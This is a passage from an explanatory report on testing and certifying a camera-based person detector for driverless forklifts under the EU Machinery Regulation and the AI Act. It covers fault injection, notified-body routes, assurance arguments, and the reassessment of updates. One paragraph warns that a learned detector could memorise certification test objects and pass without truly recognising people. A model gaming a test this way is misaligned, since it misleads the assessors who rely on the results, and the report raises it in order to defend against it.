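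A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the truck's real computer and safety controller to a simulator. The simulator generates camera images, receives the brake commands and calculates where the truck would stop. The test can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times with small changes in timing, which makes it the best test for late results and overloaded processors. If the simulator feeds the images directly into the computer, the test leaves out the camera. Engineers can instead point the real camera at a screen, as in the experiment with the phones, but the glare of a low sun on a wet floor is hard to reproduce that way. The calculated stopping point is also only as accurate as the simulator's model of the brakes and the floor.

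In a fault injection test, engineers deliberately cause faults. They cover the lens, unplug the camera, freeze the last image, delay messages and flip bits in the memory, and check each time that the truck stops or that the fault does no harm. Testing every possible fault is not feasible, as Andreasyan and colleagues point out for complex vehicle chips. A network with 12 million 8-bit parameters has 96 million bits. Flipping each bit in turn and running 1,000 test images for each flip would take about three years at 1,000 images a second. Engineers therefore test a random sample of faults and add those they consider most dangerous. The results show what happens after a fault, but they do not show how often the fault occurs or cover faults that nobody thought to inject.

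Of these tests, only the site trial includes every link at once. The truck drives on the customer's floor, in the customer's lighting and among people who were not hired for the test. The original laser scanner still protects people during the trial, and the braking tests use dummies.

Site trials include too few encounters to reveal rare problems reliably. Five trucks running 16 hours a day for two weeks would have about 3,400 encounters with people. A problem that occurs in one encounter in 1,000 would probably show up, but one that occurs in one in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing, and the requirement is one in 6 million. The trial also takes place in one season, so if it ends in September, it will not include winter jackets, wet floors at the loading dock or low sun through the open doors.

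## The assessment route and the file the assessor examines

No single test described so far can show that the camera forklift is safe enough to sell, so somebody has to weigh all the evidence together. EU law determines whether a machinery manufacturer may do this alone. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Some older summaries give the date as 14 January, which has since been corrected.

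Most manufacturers assess their own machines, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. A product in Part A always needs a notified body. A product in Part B needs one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements.

### Which forklift needs a notified body

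The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components with such behaviour. The other covers machines whose built-in systems have such behaviour and are not sold separately, and it requires third-party assessment only for those systems.

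The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. It requires the component to have a safety purpose, endanger people if it fails, and be sold separately, whereas the AI Act requires only one of the first two.

| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift with a laser scanner, a fixed speed limiter and a learned planner | Not listed | The manufacturer |
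| Laser scanner sold separately | Part B, as a protective device that detects people | The manufacturer if standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Learned person detector sold separately | Part A if it counts as "self-evolving", otherwise Part B | A notified body in either case, until standards cover such detectors |
| Forklift with its maker's own learned person detector | Part A if the detector counts as "self-evolving", otherwise not listed | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the reading |

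In the last case, the meaning of one undefined term decides whether anybody outside the company has to examine the detector.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Locherer and colleagues point out that "self-evolving" could mean any software produced by machine learning, because it evolved during training, or only software that keeps adapting after delivery. The manufacturer freezes the parameters of the forklift's detector, so the detector belongs in Part A only under the first interpretation.

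The wording of the European Union's regulation somewhat supports the narrow reading. Recital 12 describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, refers to the machine's "learning phase" and requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour. A frozen detector does not evolve in this way after it leaves the factory.

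The Danish Technological Institute (DTI), whose certification arm is a notified body, takes the broad view in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, whose working definition covers machine learning software whether it is trained before or during operation. DTI says these systems are in Part A because of characteristics such as data dependency, opacity and autonomy. A frozen network also depends on its data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

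The testing company Intertek (2025) says that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters. It prefers a "capability-based" interpretation, under which when a system learned is not decisive. But in the summary of *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, Intertek says only that pre-trained models "may" be covered if they show adaptive behaviour in operation. It is unclear whether a detector counts as adaptive merely because it gives different outputs for different images.

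The broad reading seems better. Annex III forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules where this could create a hazard, including while they learn. Few safety functions that keep learning could comply, so the narrow reading would leave the two categories nearly empty. DTI and Intertek have a commercial interest in the broad reading, since both sell assessments. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

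The answer also affects which requirements will apply. The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, and the AI requirements soon to be added to machinery law apply only to high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, the forklift with a built-in detector would not need a notified body or have to meet those requirements. If a manufacturer relies on this reading and it is wrong, the manufacturer will have sold trucks without the required assessment and may have to withdraw or recall them, whereas involving a notified body unnecessarily only adds a delay and a fee.

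### Three ways to involve a notified body

For products in Part A, the manufacturer can choose among three routes.

| Route | What the notified body examines | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination (module B), then production control (module C) | The design documents and at least one specimen; the manufacturer alone then ensures that production matches | A model built in series |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, plus the file for one model in each category | A manufacturer with many models |
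| Unit verification (module G) | The individual machine and its file | A machine built once |

In a type examination, the notified body checks that the specimen matches the documents and that the manufacturer has applied any harmonised standards correctly. Where the manufacturer has used another solution, the notified body must test whether that solution meets the legal requirements. Most of the work on a learned detector is this second kind of testing. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect conformity.

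Under module C, the manufacturer then has to ensure that every truck matches the approved type. This is easy for the network, because a checksum shows whether a truck has the approved parameter file. The camera, chip and compiled software need the same control, since replacing any of them can change the detections.

Full quality assurance gives the notified body a better view of how the manufacturer collects data and handles failures. At least one auditor must have experience with the technology, and the audits include a visit to the manufacturer's premises. The notified body later carries out periodic audits, and it may also visit unannounced and test products. But it does not examine every model, so a manufacturer with an approved quality system can still release a poor detector.

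Unit verification makes little sense for a fleet. If the notified body staged 299 encounters with each of 1,000 identical trucks, it would test the same parameters a thousand times, over 299,000 encounters. For a single large machine, however, unit verification lets the assessor test the product where it will work. If no harmonised standard sets out the tests, the notified body chooses them.

On all three routes, the manufacturer remains responsible for the product, and the notified body's number appears next to the CE marking. Notified bodies must inform each other of the certificates they refuse, so a manufacturer whose type fails cannot hide the refusal by applying to another body. Customers get less information, because the notified body may release its evaluation report on a type only if the manufacturer agrees. A warehouse operator should therefore ask for the report before buying.

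### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under those in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the product law has to incorporate the high-risk requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

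| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including compulsory third-party assessment for Part A |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements apply to machinery through machinery law, and to Section A products directly |

The European Commission has to write the AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which let it amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the 2 August 2028 deadline,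 the Commission therefore has to submit the acts by the beginning of April.

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which give a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements in Annex III. The presumption has little practical use for now because those requirements do not exist yet. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists published standards that manufacturers are likely to use for the AI Act, but each gives the presumption only once the Official Journal cites it.

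In the joint route that Locherer and colleagues described before this change, a notified body first applies one of the three machinery procedures and then carries out further checks under the AI Act. The manufacturer signs a single declaration for both laws. The first step still applies to the forklift, but the separate AI Act checks no longer apply to machinery.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted any of the delegated acts by early December 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

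### Was the move a good idea?

The legislators justified the move by the possible overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. Two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation oppose it. According to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the move followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which wanted simpler compliance and argued that this would make European firms more competitive.

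Manufacturers would have had to comply with two sets of requirements, but Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and Locherer and colleagues' account supports them. A manufacturer could extend its existing technical file and quality system instead of creating separate ones. The better argument for the move is that a single law can fit the AI requirements to machines and spare engineers from reconciling two texts.

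Ståhl and Romani worry most about the wait until August 2028, with nobody yet knowing how completely the safeguards will carry over. They argue that standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They are right, but machinery would have waited just as long without the move, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's own requirements for Section A products to 2 August 2028. The move's main disadvantage is that if the Commission missed its deadline, machinery would still have no requirements, while those for lifts would apply automatically.

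They illustrate their concern with a forklift that has a human driver and AI-supported emergency braking. The system fails to recognise a colleague, and no record allows the driver or a safety representative to find out why. The Machinery Regulation already partly solves this by requiring "self-evolving" systems that perform safety functions to record data on their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. But these records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, so the driver and the safety representative gain no right to see them. If frozen models are not "self-evolving", the duty to record would not apply to most such systems.

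### Lifts and cars

Lift law is still in Section A. If a lift door has a high-risk learned obstacle detector, the manufacturer will follow the lift law's assessment procedure, which will also cover the AI Act's requirements and the manufacturer's quality management. Locherer and colleagues explain that the AI Act gives the notified body access to the data sets and the model and lets it obtain further evidence. The same would apply to the reactor's controller if it were part of pressure equipment, which is also still in Section A.

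A notified body for machinery has no such explicit right to the data. It may never get one, because the delegated acts only add requirements to Annex III and need not reflect the AI Act's rules on access. The notified body can still refuse a certificate if the manufacturer does not provide enough evidence, but it has to negotiate for data that a lift assessor can demand.

Machinery law is stricter about third-party assessment than some laws in Section A. Toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the July amendment, a manufacturer keeps this option for a product with high-risk AI, provided that harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Machinery in Part A needs a notified body even if harmonised standards cover every requirement.

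In the EU, cars come under a separate law, which requires a national authority to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. A designated technical service carries out the tests. For fully automated vehicles, the authorities also examine the manufacturer's safety concept and audit its safety management. The assessor's task is much like that for the forklift, but a public authority grants the approval.

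In the United States, the manufacturer of the same car itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, does not approve the car before sale, but it can test cars on the market, investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer can therefore release a new detector quickly, and nobody outside the company has to read the safety argument first. But the regulator may learn about a problem only after it has appeared on the road, as happened when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

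### What goes into the file

Annex IV of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out the contents of the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. The annex does not mention an assurance argument, but a good file for a learned component needs one to connect its other parts.

| Part of the file | Contents for the camera forklift | A check the assessor can make |
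|---|---|---|
| System description | Camera, chip, parameter file, brakes, intended use and permitted warehouses | Compare the parts and checksums with those of the specimen |
| Hazard analysis | Each hazard, the measure against it and the remaining risk | Pick an output, assume it is wrong, and look for the safeguard |
| Data and model records | Sources of images, exclusions, labelling rules, training settings and known weaknesses | Relabel a random sample and search for test images in the training set |
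| Tests | Plans, raw results, failures and the version tested | Repeat some tests and add new ones |
| Assurance argument | The reasons why all this makes the truck safe enough | Follow one claim down to the raw results |

The assessor can check the labels with little work by relabelling a random sample of the images. As with staged encounters, finding no errors in a sample of 299 gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the images have a labelling error.

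The file must also contain the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, in case an authority needs it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand without ambiguity. A list of 12 million parameters hardly fits this definition, and an inspector could not learn from it which people the detector misses.

For a network, the data and test records are more informative. Annex IV requires them when sensor data control safety-related operations, but only "where appropriate" and only as a description of general characteristics, capabilities, limitations and processes. The AI Act is more demanding because, as Locherer and colleagues note, it requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developers set beforehand. The forklift's limit of one failure in 6 million encounters is such a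 threshold, and the file should show that the engineers chose it before they saw the results.

The hazard analysis must list the applicable legal requirements, including the one in Annex III that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. This is difficult for any learned component to meet. Taken literally, it rules out every person detector, since all of them eventually miss someone. However, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, Annex III requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

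The manufacturer still cannot excuse every miss by pointing to the limits of machine learning. Laser scanners are also part of the state of the art, and Annex III puts eliminating or minimising a hazard ahead of warning people about it. An assessor can therefore ask why the truck doesn't have a scanner as well as a camera. Avoiding stops for cardboard boxes is a commercial reason, and the manufacturer would have to show that the camera-only variant protects people at least as well.

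### An argument that an assessor can check

An assurance argument consists of claims, evidence, and reasons why the evidence supports the claims. The developers start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can confirm each directly, and they explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The forklift's argument might begin with the claim that the stop function fails dangerously at most once in a million hours under stated conditions.

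| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera, computer and brakes together have at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Failure rates and fault injection |
| The detector fails in at most one encounter in 6 million | Staged encounters |
| The truck has at most three encounters an hour | Counts at the customer's site |
| The compiled network detects the same people as the tested version | Comparison on the same images |
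| The truck brakes if a result is late | Delay and interruption tests |

The first three claims add up to the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. The weak point is the evidence for the detector. Staging 3,000 encounters without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000, which is 6,000 times the claimed rate. The manufacturer would then need either much stronger evidence of another kind or a design that depends less on the detector.

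Locherer and colleagues describe what a notified body needs from such an argument. The assessor should be able to see easily that the risk is tolerable, without exhaustively testing the complete system. The assessor should also be able to examine claims, reasons and evidence separately and find any weaknesses easily. If the argument has no flaws, the assessor should be confident that the system is certifiable.

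To make this possible, Locherer and colleagues adapt four characteristics from earlier work on conventional software. The first is a development process that produces the argument along with the product, using qualified tools and evidence that later projects can reuse. An argument assembled after development often lacks records that nobody thought to keep. The second is precise claims, which turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of the model.

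The third characteristic is that the models and assumptions can be validated. Locherer and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and compact networks, because assessors can understand them more easily and may already have methods for verifying them. The fourth characteristic is a rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence that the assessor can follow step by step from the top claim to a test result.

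Their case for this kind of argument is plausible, but it rests on an analysis of the laws and earlier literature. They report no trial in which assessors found more errors or worked faster. Examining claims separately can also miss failures that occur when parts that are safe alone are combined, as when the certified camera's long exposure blurs the detector's images. The argument must therefore include claims about how the parts interact.

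Doubts about individual claims also add up. If an argument depends on ten claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% if the doubts are independent. Adding claims makes an argument easier to follow but does not make it stronger.

After the sale, the manufacturer can check whether the claims still hold. Locherer and colleagues propose safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the argument has failed. Their example is an alarm after five successive missed detections of a person. If the forklift's misses were independent and occurred in 0.26% of images, about one in 8 trillion runs of five images would be all misses. A single such run would be strong evidence against independence. But the truck can detect the misses only if something else reveals the person, such as a scanner or detections just before and after the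 misses, so a person whom no sensor ever detects does not trigger the alarm.

### Recognising a weak argument

Many weak arguments contain true statements that do not support the claim.

| Statement in the file | Weakness | What the assessor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector reliably recognises people." | It gives no rate and no conditions | A failure rate per encounter and the situations it covers |
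| "It found 98% of the people in 10,000 images." | The misses may cluster on the same people | Results by encounter, posture and clothing |
| "It ran for 5,000 hours without a dangerous failure." | This supports only a rate below about one in 1,700 hours | Other evidence or a more modest claim |
| "The developers followed a certified process." | A good process can produce a poor detector | Results for the version in the truck |
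| "The operator will provide adequate lighting." | Nobody can check "adequate" | A limit in lux, and a safe response below it |

An argument can also have a gap even when each of its statements is sound. The assessor can look for a gap by assuming that every supporting claim is true and trying to describe an accident that could still happen. In the forklift's argument, all five claims could be true and the truck could still hit a person walking towards it, because its 2-metre detection distance is enough only for somebody standing still. The argument needs a sixth claim about how fast people approach.

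The assessor can also learn from the failures the developers report. A team that has tested a detector seriously will have found people it misses, and can explain what it changed as a result. If the file describes no failures, the tests were probably too easy or somebody left the failures out.

Assessors have to design their own tests carefully, because a network can learn to pass a particular test. Tests of conventional presence sensors sometimes use a black cylinder that stands in for part of a person. Locherer and colleagues warn that a learned detector could memorise a catalogue of such test objects and pass without recognising people well. They suggest that certification bodies keep representative data sets that developers have never seen, or closely supervise projects during development. A hidden data set has to change over time, because a manufacturer that submits version after version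 gradually learns what is in it.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many assessments of learned safety functions Europe's notified bodies can handle. An earlier version of DTI's page *Type testing of machines that use AI for safety functions* describes the Danish institute as one of the few organisations in Europe approved for this work. That fits the shortage that Locherer and colleagues consider possible, but DTI is advertising its own services and gives no number.

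The July amendment gives indirect evidence of a bottleneck, because the European Union cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements. The amendment also lets notified bodies that already work under Section A laws assess high-risk AI before they are separately designated under the AI Act, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The early start helps manufacturers of lifts and medical devices, but not the forklift's manufacturer, who needs a body designated under the Machinery Regulation.

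Notified bodies also need people who can judge the evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews the current methods but does not settle what an assessor should accept, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same detector. Locherer and colleagues expect smaller manufacturers to have the most trouble with the cost and staff that a good argument requires. The Machinery Regulation tells notified bodies to consider small firms when they set fees, but this does not reduce the work inside the firm.

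Retraining could strain notified bodies' capacity more than new products do. A laser scanner may need one type examination and no further approval during the five years of its certificate. If a manufacturer retrains its detector every three months, it produces 20 versions in that time, and up to 19 of them may need additional approval. A manufacturer planning such updates should check in the Commission's public database that the notified body's designation covers learned safety functions, and agree with the body in advance on how long each review will take.

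## Deciding what to reassess after a change

A manufacturer that retrains its person detector every three months cannot repeat every test each time or assume that the old results still apply, so it needs a fixed procedure for updates. The engineers describe the change, trace which claims in the assurance argument it affects, choose the tests, and compare the old and new versions on the same cases. They then check whether the law requires a new assessment, release the update in stages, and monitor the result. The legal check comes after testing because it depends partly on whether the change increases a risk, which the engineers know only once they have the test results.

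### Describing the change and tracing its effects

A useful description of a change lists the actual differences, such as the images added and removed, the training settings, the new parameter file and any new compiler or camera firmware. Checksums can confirm that the other files are unchanged. A description such as "recognises winter jackets better" gives only the improvement the developers hoped for.

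Changes outside the model are easy to overlook. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European regulation think tank, recommends that official guidance also cover changes to the surrounding system, to safeguards such as filters and thresholds, and to the organisation (for example, who monitors the product after sale). If a warehouse operator raises the score at which the detector reports a person, the forklift makes fewer needless stops but the detector misses more people, even though its parameters have not changed.

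The engineers then go through the assurance argument claim by claim. A change can make a claim false, or it can leave the claim true but make its evidence outdated. Retraining the detector on winter jackets may leave it as good as before, but the old test results were obtained with the previous parameters.

The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German standards organisations DIN and DKE, describes how engineers translate the risks of the complete system into requirements for its components, and trace the components' test results back to those risks. After a change, they can follow the same links from the changed component to every risk that depends on it.

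The tracing should include other products that use the component's output. In an invented example from CERRE, a hospital has one AI system that estimates how risky an operation is for each patient and another that raises the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm has tighter thresholds for patients with a high risk score. The supplier of the scoring system recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now corresponds to a slightly different level of risk, so the alarm may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

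Tracing also shows which tests the engineers can skip. According to CERRE, the European Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, even in a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer still needs a good reason to call something unaffected. After retraining, the manufacturer can easily give one for the brakes but cannot give one for the detector's results on crouching workers, because retraining can change any of the detector's parameters.

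### Four changes to the forklift

The table assumes that the manufacturer makes each change on its own.

| Change | Evidence that stays valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more data, with the same network design | Camera tests, hardware failure rates, stopping distances, counts of encounters | Data records, all detection tests, comparison of the compiled network with the development version, fault injection into the parameters, a short timing check |
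| New camera | Training records, stopping distances, tests of the compiler and chip | Detection tests on scenes filmed with the new camera, tests with dirt and dim light, the camera's failure rate, response time |
| New compiler | Training records, camera tests, stopping distances, detection results for the development version | Comparison of the newly compiled network with the old one, response time, the stored result for the self-test, fault injection, some staged encounters |
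| New warehouse | Measurements on the truck under conditions that also exist at the new site | Counts of encounters, light levels, stopping distances on the new floor and slopes, detection tests for new clothing, postures and backgrounds |

After retraining the component or changing the compiler, engineers can replay recorded encounters through the new version overnight. If they change the camera, the existing recordings no longer match its output, so they have to stage the scenes again, preferably with both cameras mounted side by side.

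The truck is the same in the new warehouse, so a procedure that starts only after a software release would miss this change. But if a site has three times as many encounters an hour, the allowable failure rate per encounter is only a third as high. The assumptions of use in the certificate are the best starting point for checking a new site.

If a release combines a new camera with a retrained network, either change could cause a new missed detection. Testing the old network with the new camera first takes longer but separates the two effects.

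### Comparing the two versions on the same cases

The engineers run the old and new detectors on the same recorded encounters, because separate test sets might not be equally difficult. They then count the encounters in which the old version detected the person but the new version did not.

Suppose they want to show that the new version misses fewer than 0.5% of the crouching workers whom the old one detected. The earlier formula for encounters without a failure gives the number of cases needed:

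*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598.

Engineers can support the claim with 95% confidence if they test 598 cases of crouching workers, each from a separate encounter, and find no new misses. If they divide people into 20 groups by posture, clothing and lighting, and test each group separately, they need 11,960 cases.

The test for each group does not need to be stricter just because there are 20 groups, provided that the update must pass in every group. An update that performs unacceptably in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so its chance of passing all 20 is also at most 5%.

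Good updates will usually fail too. A new version that misses only 0.1% of the old cases in each group, a fifth of the maximum acceptable rate, has a 55% chance of passing in one group but only about one chance in 157,000 of passing in all 20. Since retraining nearly always causes some new misses, the engineers should decide in advance how many to permit. For the same confidence, permitting one miss per group requires 947 cases in each group, and permitting three requires about 1,550. With three permitted, the good update passes in all 20 groups about 22% of the time, but the test needs about 31,000 cases in total.

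Passing the test falls far short of showing that the forklift meets its requirement, because 0.5% is 30,000 times the permitted rate of one failure in 6 million encounters. The comparison can catch an update that makes the detector clearly worse for some group, but the assurance argument needs other evidence to show that the truck is safe enough.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each of 19 updates misses just under 0.5% of the people in a group whom the previous version detected, the last version may miss about 9% of those whom the approved version detected, even though every update passed. The engineers should therefore compare each new version with both the originally approved version and its predecessor.

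### What to do about a new miss

The engineers should first check that the miss is real. They rerun the case on the truck's own computer and inspect the label, since somebody may have marked a coat on a hook as a person. If the detector missed only one image out of five, the truck would still have braked, so the case counts as a changed image but not as a failed encounter.

When a failure is real, the engineers look for something the missed people have in common. Suppose two of the newly missed workers were carrying boxes that hid their arms. Two misses are too few to establish a pattern, so the team treats people carrying boxes as a separate group and stages several hundred new encounters with them to check for one.

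Engineers need to count a group's corrections as well as its new misses. If the update made no difference on balance, each changed result would be equally likely to be a correction or a new miss. Nine or more new misses among ten changed cases would then occur only about 1% of the time, so such a result suggests that the group is worse off. Gains in other groups do not automatically make up for that. The engineers need to decide beforehand which groups may lose accuracy and by how much, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the new version delivers.

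They can keep the old version, retrain and test again, restrict the truck's use, or accept the miss if it is within the number they permitted. If they add the missed images to the training data, the repeat test needs fresh cases, because the detector may have learned those particular images. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots after deployment, would make every confirmed failure that leads to recertification a compulsory scenario in the new tests. That is sensible as long as those scenarios do not replace the fresh cases.

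### Does the law require a new assessment?

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change must meet several conditions, all of them together, to count as a substantial modification. The table applies these conditions to a retrained detector that has become worse at recognising crouching workers.

| Condition | Retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally after it is on the market or in service | Yes, for trucks already sold |
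| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change | Doubtful, if regular retraining was part of the plan |
| The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk | Yes |
| This requires guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength | Probably not, because the obvious remedy is to withdraw the update |

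An update can therefore make the trucks more dangerous without being a substantial modification. The manufacturer still cannot simply release it, because the holder of a type-examination certificate must report any modification that may affect conformity. For the original manufacturer, this duty is probably more important than the definition of a substantial modification. The definition matters more for a warehouse operator who installs a different detector, because a company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it.

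The AI Act's test is simpler and has no condition about guards. As CERRE explains, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so a change can be substantial even if the model stays the same.

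Machinery law now covers AI in machines, so the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification applies to the forklift. The AI Act's definition will apply to a high-risk obstacle detector in a lift door. If the manufacturer retrains the detector without having planned to and its accuracy falls below the required level, the detector will need a new assessment even if the change doesn't require a new guard.

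Most updates will be less clear. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical device software does. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rules, and its series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The periodic check is still a good idea, since the example with 19 updates shows that small changes to a product can add up to a large one.

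### Changes approved in advance

*Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, a recommendation from the German technology association VDE, states that approved medical AI generally finished learning before it went into service, so that the tests applied to one definite version. VDE proposed an "anticipatory" conformity assessment, in which the notified body approves intended changes before the device goes into service.

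In December 2022, DIN and DKE still listed specifications for assessing continually learning medical systems among the roadmap's six main recommendations. They wanted manufacturers of these systems to identify the specific risks of continued learning and to be able to reset the product to a known training state. They also called for reforming vehicle type approval to deal with systems that change.

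The law has improved since then, as both EU definitions now exclude planned changes and the AI Act has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Under this rule, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* interprets the rule as an acknowledgement that repeated assessments of such systems would be impractical. There is still no general threshold for how much worse a detector may become before the change is substantial.

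The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. The plan has three parts, which a forklift maker could adapt.

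| Part of the plan | Possible contents for the forklift |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Up to four retrainings a year on images from the approved camera, with the same network design, compiler and purpose |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Rules for collecting and labelling images, comparison in 20 groups, permitted number of new misses, timing check, staged release |
| Assessment of their impact | The risk that the detector gets worse for some people, and the reasons why the tests and a return to the old version limit it |

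A new camera or a retraining that fails the comparison would be outside this plan and need its own assessment. A plan that lists only "regular improvements to the model" would set no such limits, so a notified body would have little reason to accept it.

CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later but needs more evidence at the start. If the forklift's plan allowed three different cameras, the manufacturer would initially have to show that its procedure works with each of them. It is also uncertain how specific a plan must be under the Machinery Regulation, whose test is only whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. The regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, so planning an update does not end the duty to keep the truck safe after it.

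### Releasing the update in stages

Recorded encounters never include everything that happens in a warehouse, so the next step is to run the new detector alongside the old one. The old version still controls the brakes, and the new one only records what it would have reported, so its errors cannot hurt anyone. If the truck's chip cannot run both fast enough, the truck can store the images and a server can run the new detector on them overnight.

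This trial covers 33,600 encounters, with 50 trucks each running 16 hours a day for two weeks and having three encounters an hour. If the new version detects every person whom the old one detected, its rate of new misses is below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. This count excludes people whom both versions missed.

Eide and Holt use "shadow mode" for a different arrangement, in which a human confirms every important action before the robot carries it out. For systems returning to service after a suspension, they recommend this arrangement followed by a supervised trial and an audit. A human could confirm a route this way, but not an emergency stop that must begin within 0.6 seconds.

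The new version can then take over on a few trucks. Suppose a hidden fault makes it fail to brake once every 500 hours. This would cause about 27 failures on the first day in a fleet of 1,000 trucks running 5,000 hours a year each, but only about four in two weeks on ten trucks. As in a site trial, the trucks running the new version need a laser scanner or another independent safeguard.

A small release may still be subject to the law. CERRE points out that testing an updated system inside an existing service may count as research or as deployment of a modified system, and that deployment could trigger a new assessment. A detector that only records its results is easier to defend as a test than one that operates the brakes of ten trucks.

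The manufacturer also has to keep the old parameter file, along with the compiler, settings and firmware needed to use it. Each truck should record which version was running at every event. Otherwise, the engineers may be unable to tell whether a rise in near misses comes from the update.

### In-service indicators

The permitted failures are too rare to show quickly that an update has increased the failure rate. The fleet of 1,000 trucks has about 1.25 million encounters a month, so at the permitted rate of one failure in 6 million encounters it would average 2.5 failures a year. If the update doubled the rate, the average would rise to five. But even at the original rate, five or more failures would occur in about 11% of years.

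More frequent events give an earlier warning. If the detector has a 0.26% chance of missing each image, independently of the others, and each encounter has five images, the fleet should record about 34 pairs of successive misses a month. A rise to 60 would be very unlikely by chance, so the engineers could notice the problem within weeks.

Besides successive misses, the safety performance indicators that Locherer and colleagues propose can cover other claims in the assurance argument.

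| Claim | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's misses are nearly independent | Five successive missed detections of the same person | Slow the trucks and look for the cause |
| The truck has at most three encounters an hour | Weekly count at each site | Recalculate the permitted failure rate |
| The truck brakes if a result is late | Late results without braking | Stop using the affected version |
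| The reactor reaches its temperature limit at most once in two years | Number of times the trip acts | Check the demand rate and make the controller less aggressive |

If a claim is violated, the engineers should investigate the cause and, where needed, make an update, which then goes through the whole procedure again. They should set the limits before release, because if they wait until an alarm, they will be tempted to explain the result away and raise the limit.

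The indicators also depend on the customer. Locherer and colleagues note that monitoring over a product's lifetime needs shared infrastructure, which may not always be possible or desirable. A warehouse operator may refuse to send pictures of its staff to the manufacturer. If the truck deleted the images and sent only counts, the engineers would know that the detector had missed somebody five times but could not see why.

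### ARC-2 and assurance arguments that change with the product

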